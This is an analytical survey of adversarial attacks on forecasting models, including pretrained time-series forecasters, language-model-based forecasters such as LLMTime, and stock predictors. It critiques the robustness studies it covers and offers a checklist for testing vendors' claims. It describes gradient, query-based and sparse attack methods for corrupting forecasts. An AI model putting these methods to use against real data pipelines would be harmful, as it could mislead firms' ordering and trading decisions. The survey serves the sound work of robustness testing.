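Zhang and colleagues flip a forecast by making *a* negative and leaving *c* at zero. On raw sales this would give a target of −100 units, so the table uses *c* = 206, twice the average forecast, to reflect the series around its average.

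Each kind of target suits a different attacker. A supplier might want to scale up the whole forecast, or only the day of a promotion. A drift starts small, so a buyer who checks the first day or two against actual sales may not notice it. In the tests on pretrained forecasters, targets that changed the whole forecast were easier to reach than those that changed only one part.

Some of those searches left the forecast further from the target than it was before the attack. An attacker could do better by changing nothing, so the search failed, and its result is poor evidence that the forecaster is robust. The same is true when a larger budget produces a weaker attack, because the larger budget still allows every change the smaller one did.

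*Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several search methods on two forecasters and six datasets. The target was the original series raised by 10% of each value's magnitude. One method, adapted from Carlini and Wagner, drops the sign function and uses a standard optimiser to minimise the size of the change plus the squared distance to the target. On weather data, the average distance between a transformer's forecast and the target was 0.216 before the attack, 0.196 after one gradient-sign step, 0.125 with the iterated method and 0.093 with the optimiser. The three methods differed much less on one set of electricity-transformer data, where they reduced the distance from 0.420 to 0.359, 0.357 and 0.349 respectively. Adding a term that compares the series by frequency, so that the search also matches their cycles, reduced the distances slightly further, to 0.086 on the weather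 data and 0.340 on the electricity-transformer data.

These figures are useful for comparing search methods but are weak evidence of harm. If the target had been 10% above the clean forecast, a starting distance of 0.420 would mean that forecasts averaged more than four standard deviations from the mean, which is implausible. Feng and colleagues therefore seem to have built the target from the true future values. Moving a forecast closer to such a target probably makes it more accurate in many cases.

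### Forecasts made of random samples

Many probabilistic forecasters work by sampling. For each day, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, draws a random value from that distribution, and uses it as an input for the next day. Repeating the whole process a thousand times gives a thousand possible futures. The firm then acts on a summary of them, such as average demand on the last day. An attacker needs the slope of that summary with respect to the inputs, but this is harder to compute because the inputs affect the summary through random draws.

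Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, made the first attacks on forecasters of this kind. They compared two ways of getting the slope:

- The score-function method keeps the sampled futures fixed and computes how a change in the inputs would alter the probability of each one. It multiplies each future's summary value by the slope of its log-probability, then averages the results.
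- The reparametrisation method writes each draw as μ + ση, where μ and σ are the network's mean and standard deviation and η is a standard normal random number. With η held fixed, the whole sampled future is an ordinary function of the inputs, and software can carry the slope through it from day to day.

A one-day example shows why reparametrisation usually works better than the score-function method. Suppose demand has a mean of 100 + δ and a standard deviation of 10, so the true slope of average demand with respect to δ is 1. Under reparametrisation, each draw is 100 + δ + 10η, where η is standard normal noise, and its slope is exactly 1. Under the score-function method, each draw gives an estimate of 10η + η², which averages 1 but has a standard deviation of about 10. Estimating the slope to within 0.1 would therefore take roughly 10,000 draws. Subtracting 100 from each draw first, a standard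 correction, would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.4. Dang-Nhu and colleagues use a formula without this correction, so their comparison may exaggerate the gap between the two methods.

Reparametrisation fails for yes-or-no summaries, such as whether stock runs out. A tiny change in the inputs almost never changes the answer in any one sampled future, so the estimated slope is zero even though the probability is changing. The score-function method still works for these summaries.

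In their electricity test, Dang-Nhu and colleagues gave a recurrent network a week of hourly readings and tried to halve its forecast for the 18th hour of the next day or raise it by half. With a budget of 1.0, the reparametrisation attack lowered the forecast by at least 20% for 70% of the test windows. This budget would allow every reading to change by about 7.7% if they measured it as they did for share prices, by the square root of the sum of squared relative changes. The altered forecasts often followed the original for the first few hours and diverged later, so checking only the early hours would often have missed the attack.

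They also attacked a trading strategy that bought the shares with the highest predicted gains and sold those with the lowest. A budget of 0.016, which allows a change of 1.6% to one price or 0.16% to each of a hundred prices, was enough to make the strategy lose money. However, they built the target by reversing the shares' actual future returns, so their attacker already knew which shares would rise.

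The networks in this study are now old, but differentiating through random samples is still a problem in later attacks. GenCast, the weather model that Imgrund and colleagues attacked, generates each forecast by removing random noise in a series of steps. Their attack approximates this process with noise levels that shrink from step to step, because a mix of large and small levels keeps the search stable.

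### Attacks that only use queries

An attacker without access to the network's parameters can estimate slopes by changing inputs and watching the forecast. The finite-difference method estimates the slope for input *i* as

(g(δ + h·eᵢ) − g(δ − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where g is the quantity the attacker wants to maximise, h is a small amount and eᵢ stands for a change to input *i* alone. The attacker then uses these estimates in the same way as true slopes.

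Estimating a gradient by finite differences takes two queries per input value, so a window of 128 values needs 256 queries for a single gradient. Zhang and colleagues allowed 500 queries, too few for two full gradients, and finite differences were the weakest method in their comparison. An attacker who can send many thousands of queries might do much better.

Rounding can hide the slopes. If the shop's software rounds the forecast to whole units, changing one day's sales by 2 moves the forecast from 100 to 100.2, but the attacker still sees 100. Randomly raising or lowering each of the thirty days' sales by 2 moves the forecast by about 0.9 on average, which is often enough to change the rounded number. Methods that change many inputs together can therefore work even when changing one at a time fails.

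Liu and colleagues also estimate the gradient from queries when they attack TimeGPT. They steer the forecast towards random noise. Noise has no link between one day and the next, so a forecast that resembles it has lost the pattern in the data. This is a demanding test of the model but an odd goal for a thief, since a buyer would probably question a forecast that fluctuated randomly.

Random search tests changes to the input without estimating slopes. SimBA, the version Zhang and colleagues use, picks a random direction and takes a step along it. If the step brings the attacker closer to the goal, the search keeps it. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it picks another direction.

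In the two-input example with steps of 4, the order in which the search tries the directions matters. If it tries a first, the forecast reaches 104, and changing b then raises it to 108. If it tries b first, neither step in b changes the forecast, so the search leaves b unchanged, moves on to a, and finishes at 104. A second run with a different order could find the better answer.

A direction can also span several days. Zhang and colleagues tried smooth waves across the whole window and wavelets, which are short patterns that can cover a few days or many. Wavelets did the most damage, followed by single time steps and then waves.

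Gradient-based methods usually did more harm than random search, but not for every forecaster. When random search does more harm, the gradient method has missed a more harmful change to the input. Random search needs only queries, so someone with full access to the network can run it too. A tester should therefore run both and report the larger effect.

### One figure in many forecasts

Most of these attacks alter each input window separately, although successive windows share most of their readings. In tests with 96-hour windows, an attack may raise Monday's 9 a.m. reading for one of the 96 forecasts that use it and lower the same reading for the next. To make both changes to a single stored record, an attacker would have to rewrite it every hour.

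If the attacker can make a fresh set of changes each night, they can hold the thirty-day forecaster's output at 106 every day. They can't do this if each figure can have only one false value. Over thirty days, each figure is multiplied by all 20 positive weights and all 10 negative ones. These weights add up to 1, so a budget of 2 can raise the long-run average forecast by at most 2, to 102. The attacker can still reach 106 on any one day by choosing the previous thirty false values to raise that day's forecast. Limiting each figure to one false value therefore protects a firm that acts on every forecast much more than a firm that places one large order for the season.

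Su and colleagues built this constraint into an attack. For each reading, they add up the gradients from all the windows that contain it, then take a step in the direction of the sum:

gₜ = Σ ∇L(window i), over every window *i* that includes time *t*.

All the windows then share the same false value. The attack repeats this ten times and adds momentum, a running total of past gradients that keeps the search from changing direction too easily.

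In the traffic test with TimesNet, most gradient attacks without the constraint raised the mean squared error by 86% to 105%. The new attack, which respects the constraint, raised it by 15.5%. Su and colleagues also adapted the older attacks by randomly choosing one of the conflicting false values for each reading. The adapted attacks raised the error by at most 3.8%. Random choice is crude, though, and using the most common direction of change might have weakened the attacks less.

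Attacks that obey the constraint still do damage. Averaged over four forecasters, the new attack raised the error by 9.5% on traffic, 10.9% on electricity-transformer data and 25.7% on electricity use. The largest increase was 55.6%, from 0.154 to 0.240, for a transformer model called iTransformer on electricity use. Under attack, iTransformer was still slightly more accurate than TimesNet on clean data, which had an error of 0.259. A firm that chose between the two only by percentage increase in error under attack would pick the worse forecaster.

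This attacker also needs almost eight days of later data to choose each false reading, because the attack measures error against true values. The last window that contains a given reading ends 95 hours after it, and the forecast from that window covers another 96 hours. A tester working with old records has this data, but someone altering readings as they arrive does not.

### Acting before the next figure arrives

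A live attacker has to choose today's false value without knowing tomorrow's true one. This hardly matters for a linear forecaster, because the weights are fixed and the attacker can plan a month ahead. In a nonlinear network, the value of a change may depend on figures that haven't arrived yet. If the firm in the two-input example enters the discount a day before the sales figure, an attacker who looks only at current slopes will leave the discount unchanged and reach only 104, because reaching 108 requires a plan for both days.

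In INTARG, Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues used minute-by-minute electricity data from homes to study an attacker who acts in real time. The attacker knows the forecaster's parameters but sees only a limited stretch of recent data, and alters the data at fewer than 10% of time steps. Each attack happens only when the forecaster's prediction interval, the range predicted to contain the next value, is at least as wide as a threshold set near the top of the recent range of widths.

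On the attacked steps, the forecaster's error under a selective attack was up to 2.17 times as high as under a non-selective attack on one dataset, and up to 2.42 times as high on the other. These ratios were largest for the smallest budget. With the strongest method and the largest budget on the first dataset, the error was 0.393 under the selective attack and 0.348 under the non-selective one, a difference of only 13%. The selective attacks were also harder for a detector to distinguish from clean data.

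It is hard to tell how much of this extra error the attack caused. A wide interval normally indicates low confidence, but Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe it as a sign of high confidence. Their attack therefore targets moments such as sudden peaks in demand, when the forecast would probably have been poor anyway. The study compares the two attacks but doesn't report the clean error at those moments, so the ratios don't show how much weaker a live attack is.

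The rule also leaves the input clean whenever the attack isn't triggered, which suggests that earlier false readings disappear from the window, although a real attacker could not retract them.

A tester can simulate an attack by replaying old data one step at a time. At each step, the attacker receives only the figures that had arrived by then, and each false value stays in the record. The tester then compares the resulting forecasts with those the model makes from clean data at the same steps.

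## What tests of current forecasters have found

Pretrained forecasters are natural targets for attack because many firms rely on the same few models and developers often publish the weights. Zhang and colleagues ran gradient and query attacks on six of them. The damage ranged from almost none to errors dozens of times larger than normal. A buyer who ranked the models by these results alone could choose badly, because the results depend heavily on which attack the tester ran and how accurate each model was beforehand.

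### Six models on eight datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested TimesFM from Google, Chronos from Amazon, Moirai from Salesforce, TimeMoE, UniTS, and TabPFN-TS, which adapts a model built for tables. They used the models as released and gave each one the latest 128 values of a single series. The datasets come from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark, and include electricity use, solar power, road traffic, weather, births and retail sales. The retail sales data contain 118 series, which the models forecast 30 days or 8 weeks ahead.

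Four of the six models were attacked with 300 steps of projected gradient descent, and all six with SimBA, a random search. Each attack was run with 16 budgets. Each budget combined a limit on how much of the window the attacker could alter (the latest 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) with a limit on how much each value could change (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the window's variance). The main scores are averages over all 16 budgets.

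Zhang and colleagues measure error as the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute actual values. An error of 0.2 therefore means that forecasts miss by 20% of average sales, and forecasting zero every day gives an error of exactly 1. They then score an untargeted attack by its relative error deviation, or RED:

RED = (E_attacked − E_clean) / (E_clean + c).

E_clean and E_attacked are the errors before and after the attack, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the attack had no effect, and a score of 1 means it doubled the error. For targeted attacks, the errors are distances from the attacker's chosen forecast and the numerator changes sign, so a higher score still means a more successful attack.

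The table shows the results for retail sales. The errors under attack are rough estimates, equal to the clean error times 1 + RED.

| Model | Clean error | RED, gradient attack | Error, gradient attack | RED, random search | Error, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.80 | 45.28 | 37 | 3.99 | 4.0 |
| UniTS | 0.83 | 1.46 | 2.0 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| Moirai | 1.29 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
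| TimeMoE | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| Chronos | 0.75 | not run | – | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.44 | not run | – | 2.17 | 4.6 |

With an error of 37, forecasts for an item selling 100 units a day would be off by about 3,700 units. No buyer would place that order, so the figure shows extreme sensitivity but is a poor guide to likely losses. A smaller change that moved the forecast to 130 would be more dangerous. TimesFM's gradient scores were between 14.59 and 48.79 on the eight datasets, while no other model scored above 1.63. Its results also varied widely, so a few windows with very large errors may account for much of the average.

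These sales series were hard to forecast even without an attack. The best model's error on clean data was 0.75, only a quarter lower than the error from forecasting zero every day. The results may not apply to retailers whose products sell more regularly.

### Why TimeMoE's low score is misleading

The gradient attack raised TimeMoE's error on the sales data by only 8%, the smallest increase in the table, but random search raised it by 71%. The gradient attack therefore missed input changes that do more harm, and the 71% increase is a lower bound on the worst case. Random search raised TimeMoE's error more than the gradient attack did on all eight datasets.

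TimeMoE is a mixture of experts, a network with many subnetworks and a gate that sends each input to a few of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gate disrupts the gradient. Suppose one expert predicts 100 when yesterday's sales were 101 or less, and another predicts 110 when they were higher. If yesterday's sales were 100, the gradient is zero, because a tiny increase would not change which expert is used. A gradient attack would therefore leave the sales figure unchanged, while a random search that tried adding 2 would raise the forecast to 110. Researchers use the term "gradient masking" for this false appearance of robustness.

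Chronos and TabPFN-TS have no scores for gradient-based attacks because they sort values into bins, and a tiny change usually leaves a value in the same bin. Binning gives little protection, though, because an attacker with the weights could compute gradients using a smooth approximation of it. The random-search scores for these models are therefore lower limits on their vulnerability too.

Even when gradients are usable, a gradient-based attack with poorly chosen settings can miss input changes that increase forecast error. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), attacks that needed no model caused at least 33% more error than projected gradient descent with a small step size.

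The evidence of robustness is stronger for UniTS, which held up fairly well against both attacks. Its random-search scores never exceeded 0.23, although the gradient attack more than doubled its error on sales. Zhang and colleagues attribute its robustness to training on several kinds of task, but they did not compare it with a version trained only on forecasting.

### Errors against the true value

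The study describes its untargeted attack as pushing the forecast away from the clean forecast, but the published scores must measure lost accuracy, by comparing forecasts with the true values. The clean forecast is at distance zero from itself, so if the scores were relative to that distance, all of them would be enormous and none could be negative. UniTS scored −0.01 under random search on the births data.

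In the thirty-day example with actual sales of 104, lowering the forecast from 100 to 94 gives a RED of 1.5, while raising it to 106 gives a RED of −0.5. Both attacks change the shop's order by 6 units.

The attack itself may also have used the true values. A gradient search that uses the clean forecast as its reference can't leave its starting point without a random start. Zhang and colleagues don't describe a random start, though they may have used one. If they used the true values instead, their attacker knew more than any real attacker could.

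A small clean error also inflates the ratio. If actual sales in the example are 101, lowering the forecast to 94 raises the error from 1 to 7, and the RED is 6 instead of 1.5. On the births data, random search gave TimesFM a RED of 3.16 and TabPFN-TS a RED of 2.50. Their clean errors were 0.02 and 0.10, so their errors under attack were roughly 0.08 and 0.35. A buyer expecting this attack would therefore do better with TimesFM, despite its higher RED. Zhang and colleagues recognise the problem and also plot the errors themselves.

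The published clean errors for Moirai and TabPFN-TS are doubtful. For both models, the mean absolute error equals the root mean squared error to two decimal places on all eight datasets. The two measures are equal only when every forecast error is the same size, so one column is probably a copy of the other. If the root mean squared errors are correct, both models' mean absolute errors are lower than the table shows.

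Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the more accurate models are often more vulnerable. Their measure of vulnerability divides by the error on clean data, which would produce some of this pattern by itself. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 forecasters with simulated faults, such as stuck sensors and failures that spread from one series to others. The model with the second-lowest error on clean data had the highest error under these faults, so this reversal was not just an effect of dividing by clean error. However, accuracy rankings changed mainly when the fault altered the process that generated the data. When it only corrupted the recorded values, as most attackers would, the models that were best on clean data generally remained best.

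### How much of the damage would noise do?

The study's limits on the size of changes depend on variance, so how much change they allow depends on whether Zhang and colleagues normalised the series first. They probably did, since a search step of 0.05 suits data with a variance near 1. The limits would then range from a quarter of a standard deviation to one standard deviation. For a shop whose daily sales have a standard deviation of 5, that is 1.25 to 5 units, compared with ordinary corrections of about 1 unit. Without normalisation, the same settings would allow changes of 6.25 to 25 units, but the gradient search could change a value by at most 15 units because it takes 300 steps of 0.05.

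Random errors of this size considerably worsen forecasts on their own. *EIDOS* (2026) reports tests of Chronos-2, a later model in the Chronos family, on GIFT-Eval. The error measure is the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the actual value. Noise of 0.2 standard deviations raised the error by 9%, and noise of 0.8 standard deviations raised it by 51%. Random bursts of spikes doubled the error at the highest rate tested.

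The older Chronos had a RED of 0.58 on sales under random search, so noise might have done similar damage. This comparison is loose because the models, data and error measures differ, but Zhang and colleagues report no test with random changes of the same size. We therefore can't tell from their moderate scores how much harm came from choosing the changes well. TimesFM's gradient scores are too high for noise to be a likely explanation.

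Liu and colleagues did include this comparison when they attacked language-model-based forecasters on five datasets. They attacked LLMTime, which writes a series as text and prompts a general language model to continue it, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA and Mistral as the language model. They also attacked TimeLLM, which adapts a language model to numerical series, and the pretrained forecaster TimeGPT.

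The attack did much more harm than noise to TimeGPT's exchange-rate forecasts, but neither had much effect on one set of electricity-transformer data. The limit on changes to the data, 2% of each dataset's mean, may explain part of this difference. Exchange rates usually move by less than 1% a day, so a 2% change is large for them, but it may be tiny for a series that regularly doubles and halves. The general language models in these tests are now several generations old, so their errors are a poor guide to how current models would perform, but comparing an attack with noise is still a good way to test newer models.

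Many attackers would also be unable to change all 96 values in a window. *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting* presents a version that alters only a few time steps. There are about 1.3 trillion ways to choose 9 steps out of 96, too many to test, so the attack uses subspace pursuit, which keeps a short list of promising steps and revises it during the search.

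### Recent values, long windows and large models

Zhang and colleagues identified the 25 values in each window where a small change would affect the forecast most. Most were near the end of the window, just before the forecast begins. For a retailer, those are the figures that staff have had the least time to correct. Moirai was sensitive at similar positions across datasets, perhaps because it processes the window in blocks of fixed length.

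A longer input window made forecasts from unaltered data more accurate but attacks more harmful. When the attacker could alter half the window, extending it from 128 to 512 values increased the error under a gradient attack more than sevenfold. But the attacker could also change four times as many values, 256 instead of 64. A firm deciding how much history to use would do better to test with a fixed number of altered values than a fixed share. When Zhang and colleagues revised the study in December 2025, they still reported that forecasts were more vulnerable to changes near the forecast and with longer windows.

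Larger models were generally more vulnerable to gradient attacks, but vulnerability to random search had no clear relation to size. Gradients may be more useful for attacking large models. TimesFM was an exception, as its 200-million-parameter model was more vulnerable than its 500-million-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's poor accuracy on unperturbed data, which lowers its RED. The two models also appear to be different releases, so they may differ in more than size.

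### Which versions have these tests covered?

Developers have since replaced most of the models in the six-model study. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) and *Decouple to Reuse* (2026) describe the main changes between releases. The table matches these changes to the tests. Its older version numbers are inferred from the models' sizes and designs.

| Family | Releases in the six-model study | Later releases | Tests of later releases |
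|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 1.0 and 2.0 | 2.5 and TimesFM-3 | Gradient attacks on 2.5, on four electricity series |
| Chronos | First generation | Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 | Noise and missing data, on Chronos-2 |
| Moirai | First generation | 2.0 | None in the studies discussed here |

TimesFM 2.5 has 200 million parameters, the same as TimesFM 1.0, so a buyer could easily apply the older model's scores to it by mistake. It accepts a much longer window than TimesFM 1.0 and predicts quantiles. In a master's project, *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing*, Achar (2026) divided a window of 1,024 values into quarters and attacked the quarter with the steepest slopes. Editing one layer of the network to undo the damage made the mean squared error 96 to 860 times smaller than under attack. These ratios depend on how small the error became after the repair,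 so they can't be compared with the RED scores for TimesFM 1.0.

Chronos-Bolt takes in blocks of values and outputs all its quantiles in a single pass, whereas the original Chronos generates its forecast one token at a time. This change probably makes gradient attacks easier, so the original model's scores against random-search attacks could give Chronos-Bolt users too much confidence.

Many newer models also accept missing values directly, so an attacker who blocks readings has no gap-filling rule to exploit. *$t_0$* (2026) introduces a forecaster of that name and compares it with two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TiRex. With 75% of the values missing at random, the error was 1.27 times its normal level for Chronos-2, 1.50 for TiRex and 1.56 for $t_0$, but on a series of COVID deaths it was 4.4 to 6.5 times the normal level. Scattered gaps did more harm than the same number of missing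 values in continuous runs, because they affected every block of input. An attacker might therefore do more damage by spreading out the gaps.

### Reading a robustness result

Suppose a vendor reports that a gradient attack with a budget of half a standard deviation raised its forecaster's error from 20% of sales to only 22%. A buyer can check the result in four steps:

1. Convert the budget into the units of the data. For the shop, half a standard deviation is 2.5 units a day. This is more than a normal correction, but too small for the shop's software to flag.
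2. Make random changes of the same size to the same windows. If they raise the error to 21.5%, the attack did little better than chance and may have failed. For a forecaster that samples its answers, the buyer should also repeat the clean forecast to see how much it varies by itself.
3. Run an attack that doesn't use gradients, and keep the more harmful result. If random search raises the error to 30%, the vendor's 22% is far too low. A larger budget should never do less harm either.
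4. Compare the errors with those of a simple forecast under its own worst attack. If a 30-day average has an error of 25% on clean data and 27% under attack, the vendor's forecaster is better on clean data and worse under attack. The choice then depends on how often the buyer expects someone to alter the data.

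## Testing the network's internal features

The tests described so far perturb a forecaster's inputs and measure how much its output changes. Researchers also perturb its latent features, the numbers the network computes internally to represent the data. They use the term "latent perturbation" for two very different operations.

A hidden-layer perturbation directly changes the numbers a forecaster computes inside its network after taking in the data. This requires access to the running program, so someone who can only falsify sales records can't do it. Anyone with that access could overwrite the forecast itself. Developers use these perturbations to train a network or diagnose its weaknesses.

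A decoded perturbation uses a separate generative model, which compresses records into a few latent numbers and decodes those numbers back into records. The attacker changes the latent numbers and decodes them into a complete, realistic record, such as a month of sales with matching promotions and customer counts. The attacker could then submit that record to the firm.

### A stock predictor trained on hidden changes

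Adv-ALSTM, a network introduced by Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, predicts whether a share price will rise or fall the next day. It takes 11 features for each of the last few days, such as the opening price relative to the close. An LSTM processes them and produces a list of hidden numbers for each day. An attention layer then computes a weighted average of these lists, and the network joins this average to the last day's list. The result is a hidden vector e of 8 to 64 numbers. The output is a weighted sum,

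ŷ = w·e + b,

and the network predicts a rise if ŷ is positive and a fall if it is negative.

Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ), where y is +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall. At each step, the method computes the gradient g of this loss with respect to e and adds a change of L2 length ε in that direction:

r = ε · g / ‖g‖.

It then minimises a combined loss,

Σ loss(y, ŷ) + β Σ loss(y, ŷ_adv) + (α/2)‖Θ‖²,

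where ŷ_adv is the output for e + r, β is the weight given to the perturbed examples, and the last term penalises large parameters Θ. Feng and colleagues perturb e instead of the prices because computing gradients back through every day is slow, and because changes on different days might interact.

The last step of the network is linear, so the formula for r simplifies. Whenever the loss is positive, the gradient with respect to e is −y·w. The harmful change therefore always lies along the output weights, whatever the stock or the day, and it lowers yŷ by ε‖w‖. Leaving aside the penalty on Θ, the combined loss for one example becomes

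(1 + β)(1 − yŷ) + βε‖w‖.

This is the ordinary loss, scaled up, plus a penalty on the length of the output weights. The formula probably applies to almost every example, because Adv-ALSTM's outputs lie roughly between −0.6 and 0.6 and the loss reaches zero only at 1 or −1. The method therefore works much like regularisation, a standard way to stop a network from fitting noise in its training data. Feng and colleagues tuned a general penalty on all the parameters of the normally trained network but did not try a separate penalty on the output weights, which might have done as well.

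The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on two sets of US stocks.

| Model | 88 stocks, late 2015 | 50 stocks, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, normal training | 54.90 | 51.94 |
| Same network, random noise added to inputs in training | 55.08 | 52.43 |
| StockNet, an earlier model | 54.96 | 51.93 |
| Adv-ALSTM | 57.20 | 53.05 |

Adv-ALSTM's accuracy was on average 3.11% higher than StockNet's in relative terms, or about 1.7 percentage points. Both tests leave out days when the price moved by less than about half a percent, though a trader could not identify those days in advance.

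All these figures come from unaltered prices, so they are evidence of better generalisation (more accurate predictions on new data), which was the stated aim. There is much less evidence on security. In the one robustness test, Feng and colleagues perturbed the hidden vector of both networks, and the normally trained network's accuracy fell about four times as much as the adversarially trained network's. They did not test either network on false prices.

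In *Can Perturbations Help Reduce Investment Risks?*, Cheng, Huang and Zheng (2024) trained models to rank stocks so that an investor can buy the top five each day. To reduce risk, their split variational adversarial training perturbs each stock's feature vector and multiplies the resulting loss by the stock's actual return. This makes the ranking resist perturbations to stocks that rose but become more sensitive to perturbations to stocks that fell, because their returns are negative. A small generative model produces the perturbations to represent varied sources of risk.

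On NASDAQ stocks in 2017, the method raised an existing network's Sharpe ratio (the return above a risk-free rate divided by its volatility) from 1.42 to 3.10 and cut the worst daily loss from 6.37% to 3.29%. Holding the whole market gave a ratio of 2.43 and a worst daily loss of 2.57%. Half of this training makes the network more vulnerable to attackers, because someone trying to promote a failing stock could benefit from a model that reacts strongly to small changes in that stock's features.

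### Which hidden changes can real data cause?

Suppose a network has two hidden numbers, with output weights of 3 and 4. The most harmful hidden change of length 0.1 is (0.06, 0.08), which points in the same direction as the weights and shifts the output by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. Suppose also that the second number depends only on the day of the week, which the firm takes from its own clock. An attacker who alters the inputs can then change only the first number. The most harmful change of the same length that the attacker can make is (0.1, 0), which shifts the output by 0.3, so the hidden-layer test overstates the harm by two thirds.

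The test can also understate the harm if the hidden budget is too small. A budget of 0.1, for example, is too small if false data can move the first number by 0.3, which shifts the output by 0.9.

The gap could be much wider in a larger network. Someone who can only slightly alter one sales figure can move the hidden vector along just one line. If the vector has 64 numbers and the line has no particular relation to the output weights, the forecast typically shifts by an eighth of the most that a hidden change of that length could cause. The actual fraction is probably higher, because training favours features that respond to the data.

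*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) studies how few input directions matter, using a classifier's parameters to identify a small set of them. Removing those directions from the attacks reduced the attacks' success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25.42%. The paper also argues that constraining a network layer by layer is stricter than robustness requires and reduces the network's ability to fit complex patterns. In the two-number example, some of the training against the full 0.5 shift would defend against a change that no data could cause.

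The length of a hidden change has no fixed meaning either. If a developer halves the output weights to 1.5 and 2 and doubles both hidden numbers, every forecast stays the same, but a hidden change of length 0.1 now shifts the output by 0.25 instead of 0.5. The network looks twice as robust, although someone who alters the data can do as much harm as before. Some of Adv-ALSTM's apparent robustness could come from this kind of rescaling, because its training penalises large output weights.

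One remedy is to measure each hidden value against its normal spread. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tries this, and also clips perturbed values to the range seen in unaltered data. The method is meant to prepare models for failures that developers have not foreseen, and the threat model explicitly excludes an attacker with access to the hidden layer.

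For some linear models, a tester can convert changes in the internal features into exactly equivalent changes in the input. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) proves this for a standard attack on principal component analysis, which summarises data as a few weighted sums. In a deep network, the tester has to measure how much real input changes alter the features in each layer.

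### Are hidden features more robust than inputs?

Two studies of image classifiers reach opposite conclusions, largely because they set the budget for hidden-layer attacks differently. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) found that hidden layers were less robust than inputs in networks that had already undergone adversarial training on their inputs. For each hidden layer, they attacked the input, measured the largest change each attack caused in any one of the layer's values, and set the budget in proportion to the average of these changes. Hidden-layer attacks within that budget generally did more harm than attacks on the input.

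This budget is better than an arbitrary length, but it probably still lets the hidden-layer attack shift the features too far. If an input attack shifts two hidden numbers by 0.1 and 0.02, the budget is the larger shift, 0.1, and the hidden-layer attack may shift both numbers by that amount. With output weights of 3 and 4, the output then moves by 0.7 instead of 0.38.

Kumari and colleagues also turned their hidden changes into attacks that someone could carry out. They first found a harmful change to the hidden features, then searched for an altered image whose features came close to the changed ones. On handwritten digits, this reduced accuracy to about 91%, compared with about 93% under projected gradient descent. On two sets of colour photographs, the two attacks' results differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. An attacker who could alter only the images therefore gained little or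 nothing from the weakness in the hidden layers.

The study that found hidden features more robust concerns split computing, in which a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the hidden features to a server that runs the rest. An outsider can reach these features by intercepting the message. A trading firm that buys features, such as numerical summaries of news, from a vendor would be similarly exposed.

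Zhang, Abdi and Restuccia (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Latent Representations of Neural Networks*, ran ten kinds of attack on such networks. Attacking the hidden features instead of the image reduced the success rate by 57% on average and by up to 88%. In their theoretical argument, they compare attacks that destroy the same amount of information about the right answer, but in their experiments they limited changes to the image and to the hidden features to the same numerical size, such as 0.01. Pixels run from 0 to 1 but hidden features have no fixed range, so a change of that size can be large for one and tiny for the other.

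The advantage also depended on a bottleneck, a narrow layer that forces the network to compress the data. In networks with a bottleneck, one of the attacks succeeded about 87% more often on the input than on the hidden features. In networks that had no bottleneck and only stored their features less precisely, the difference was 0.25%. Narrowing the bottleneck further, from 12 channels to 3, made the network no more robust and cut its ordinary accuracy from 77% to 70%.

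Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* that compression can itself create weaknesses. They trained small networks to pass evidence about six categories through two hidden numbers. Six directions cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions, so evidence for one category also affects the scores of others. Gradient attacks exploited this overlap, changing inputs in nearly the direction predicted from it. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.97, where 1 means identical, while random changes scored 0. A tester who knows how a network arranges its features may therefore be able to predict which inputs an attacker would change.

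Robustness in a late layer doesn't guarantee robustness to altered inputs. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, trained image classifiers with changes to both the input and selected hidden layers. When the hidden changes were in early layers, the classifier still got 47.06% of images right under attack. When they were only in deeper layers, it got 0.00% right, no better than the 0.01% from one-step training on inputs alone. Adv-ALSTM perturbs only its last hidden vector. This result is a reason to test it on altered prices before trusting it, although photographs are very different from share prices.

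Ranking defences by how stable hidden features remain under attack can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits, 45 of them with one of three kinds of attack. They measured how far an attack moved each image's hidden features relative to the typical distance between two unaltered images, which largely avoids the problem of scale. When each network faced the kind of attack it had trained on, the hidden features moved most in the networks that lost the least accuracy.

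Those networks had faced an easier test. At the same nominal budget, their attack cost an undefended network 5.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the fast gradient sign method cost it 23.2. With every network under the gradient sign attack at the largest budget, the two measures agreed:

| Training | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Movement of hidden features |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 85.6 | 0.414 |
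| The easier attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| Gradient sign attack | 32.6 | 0.206 |

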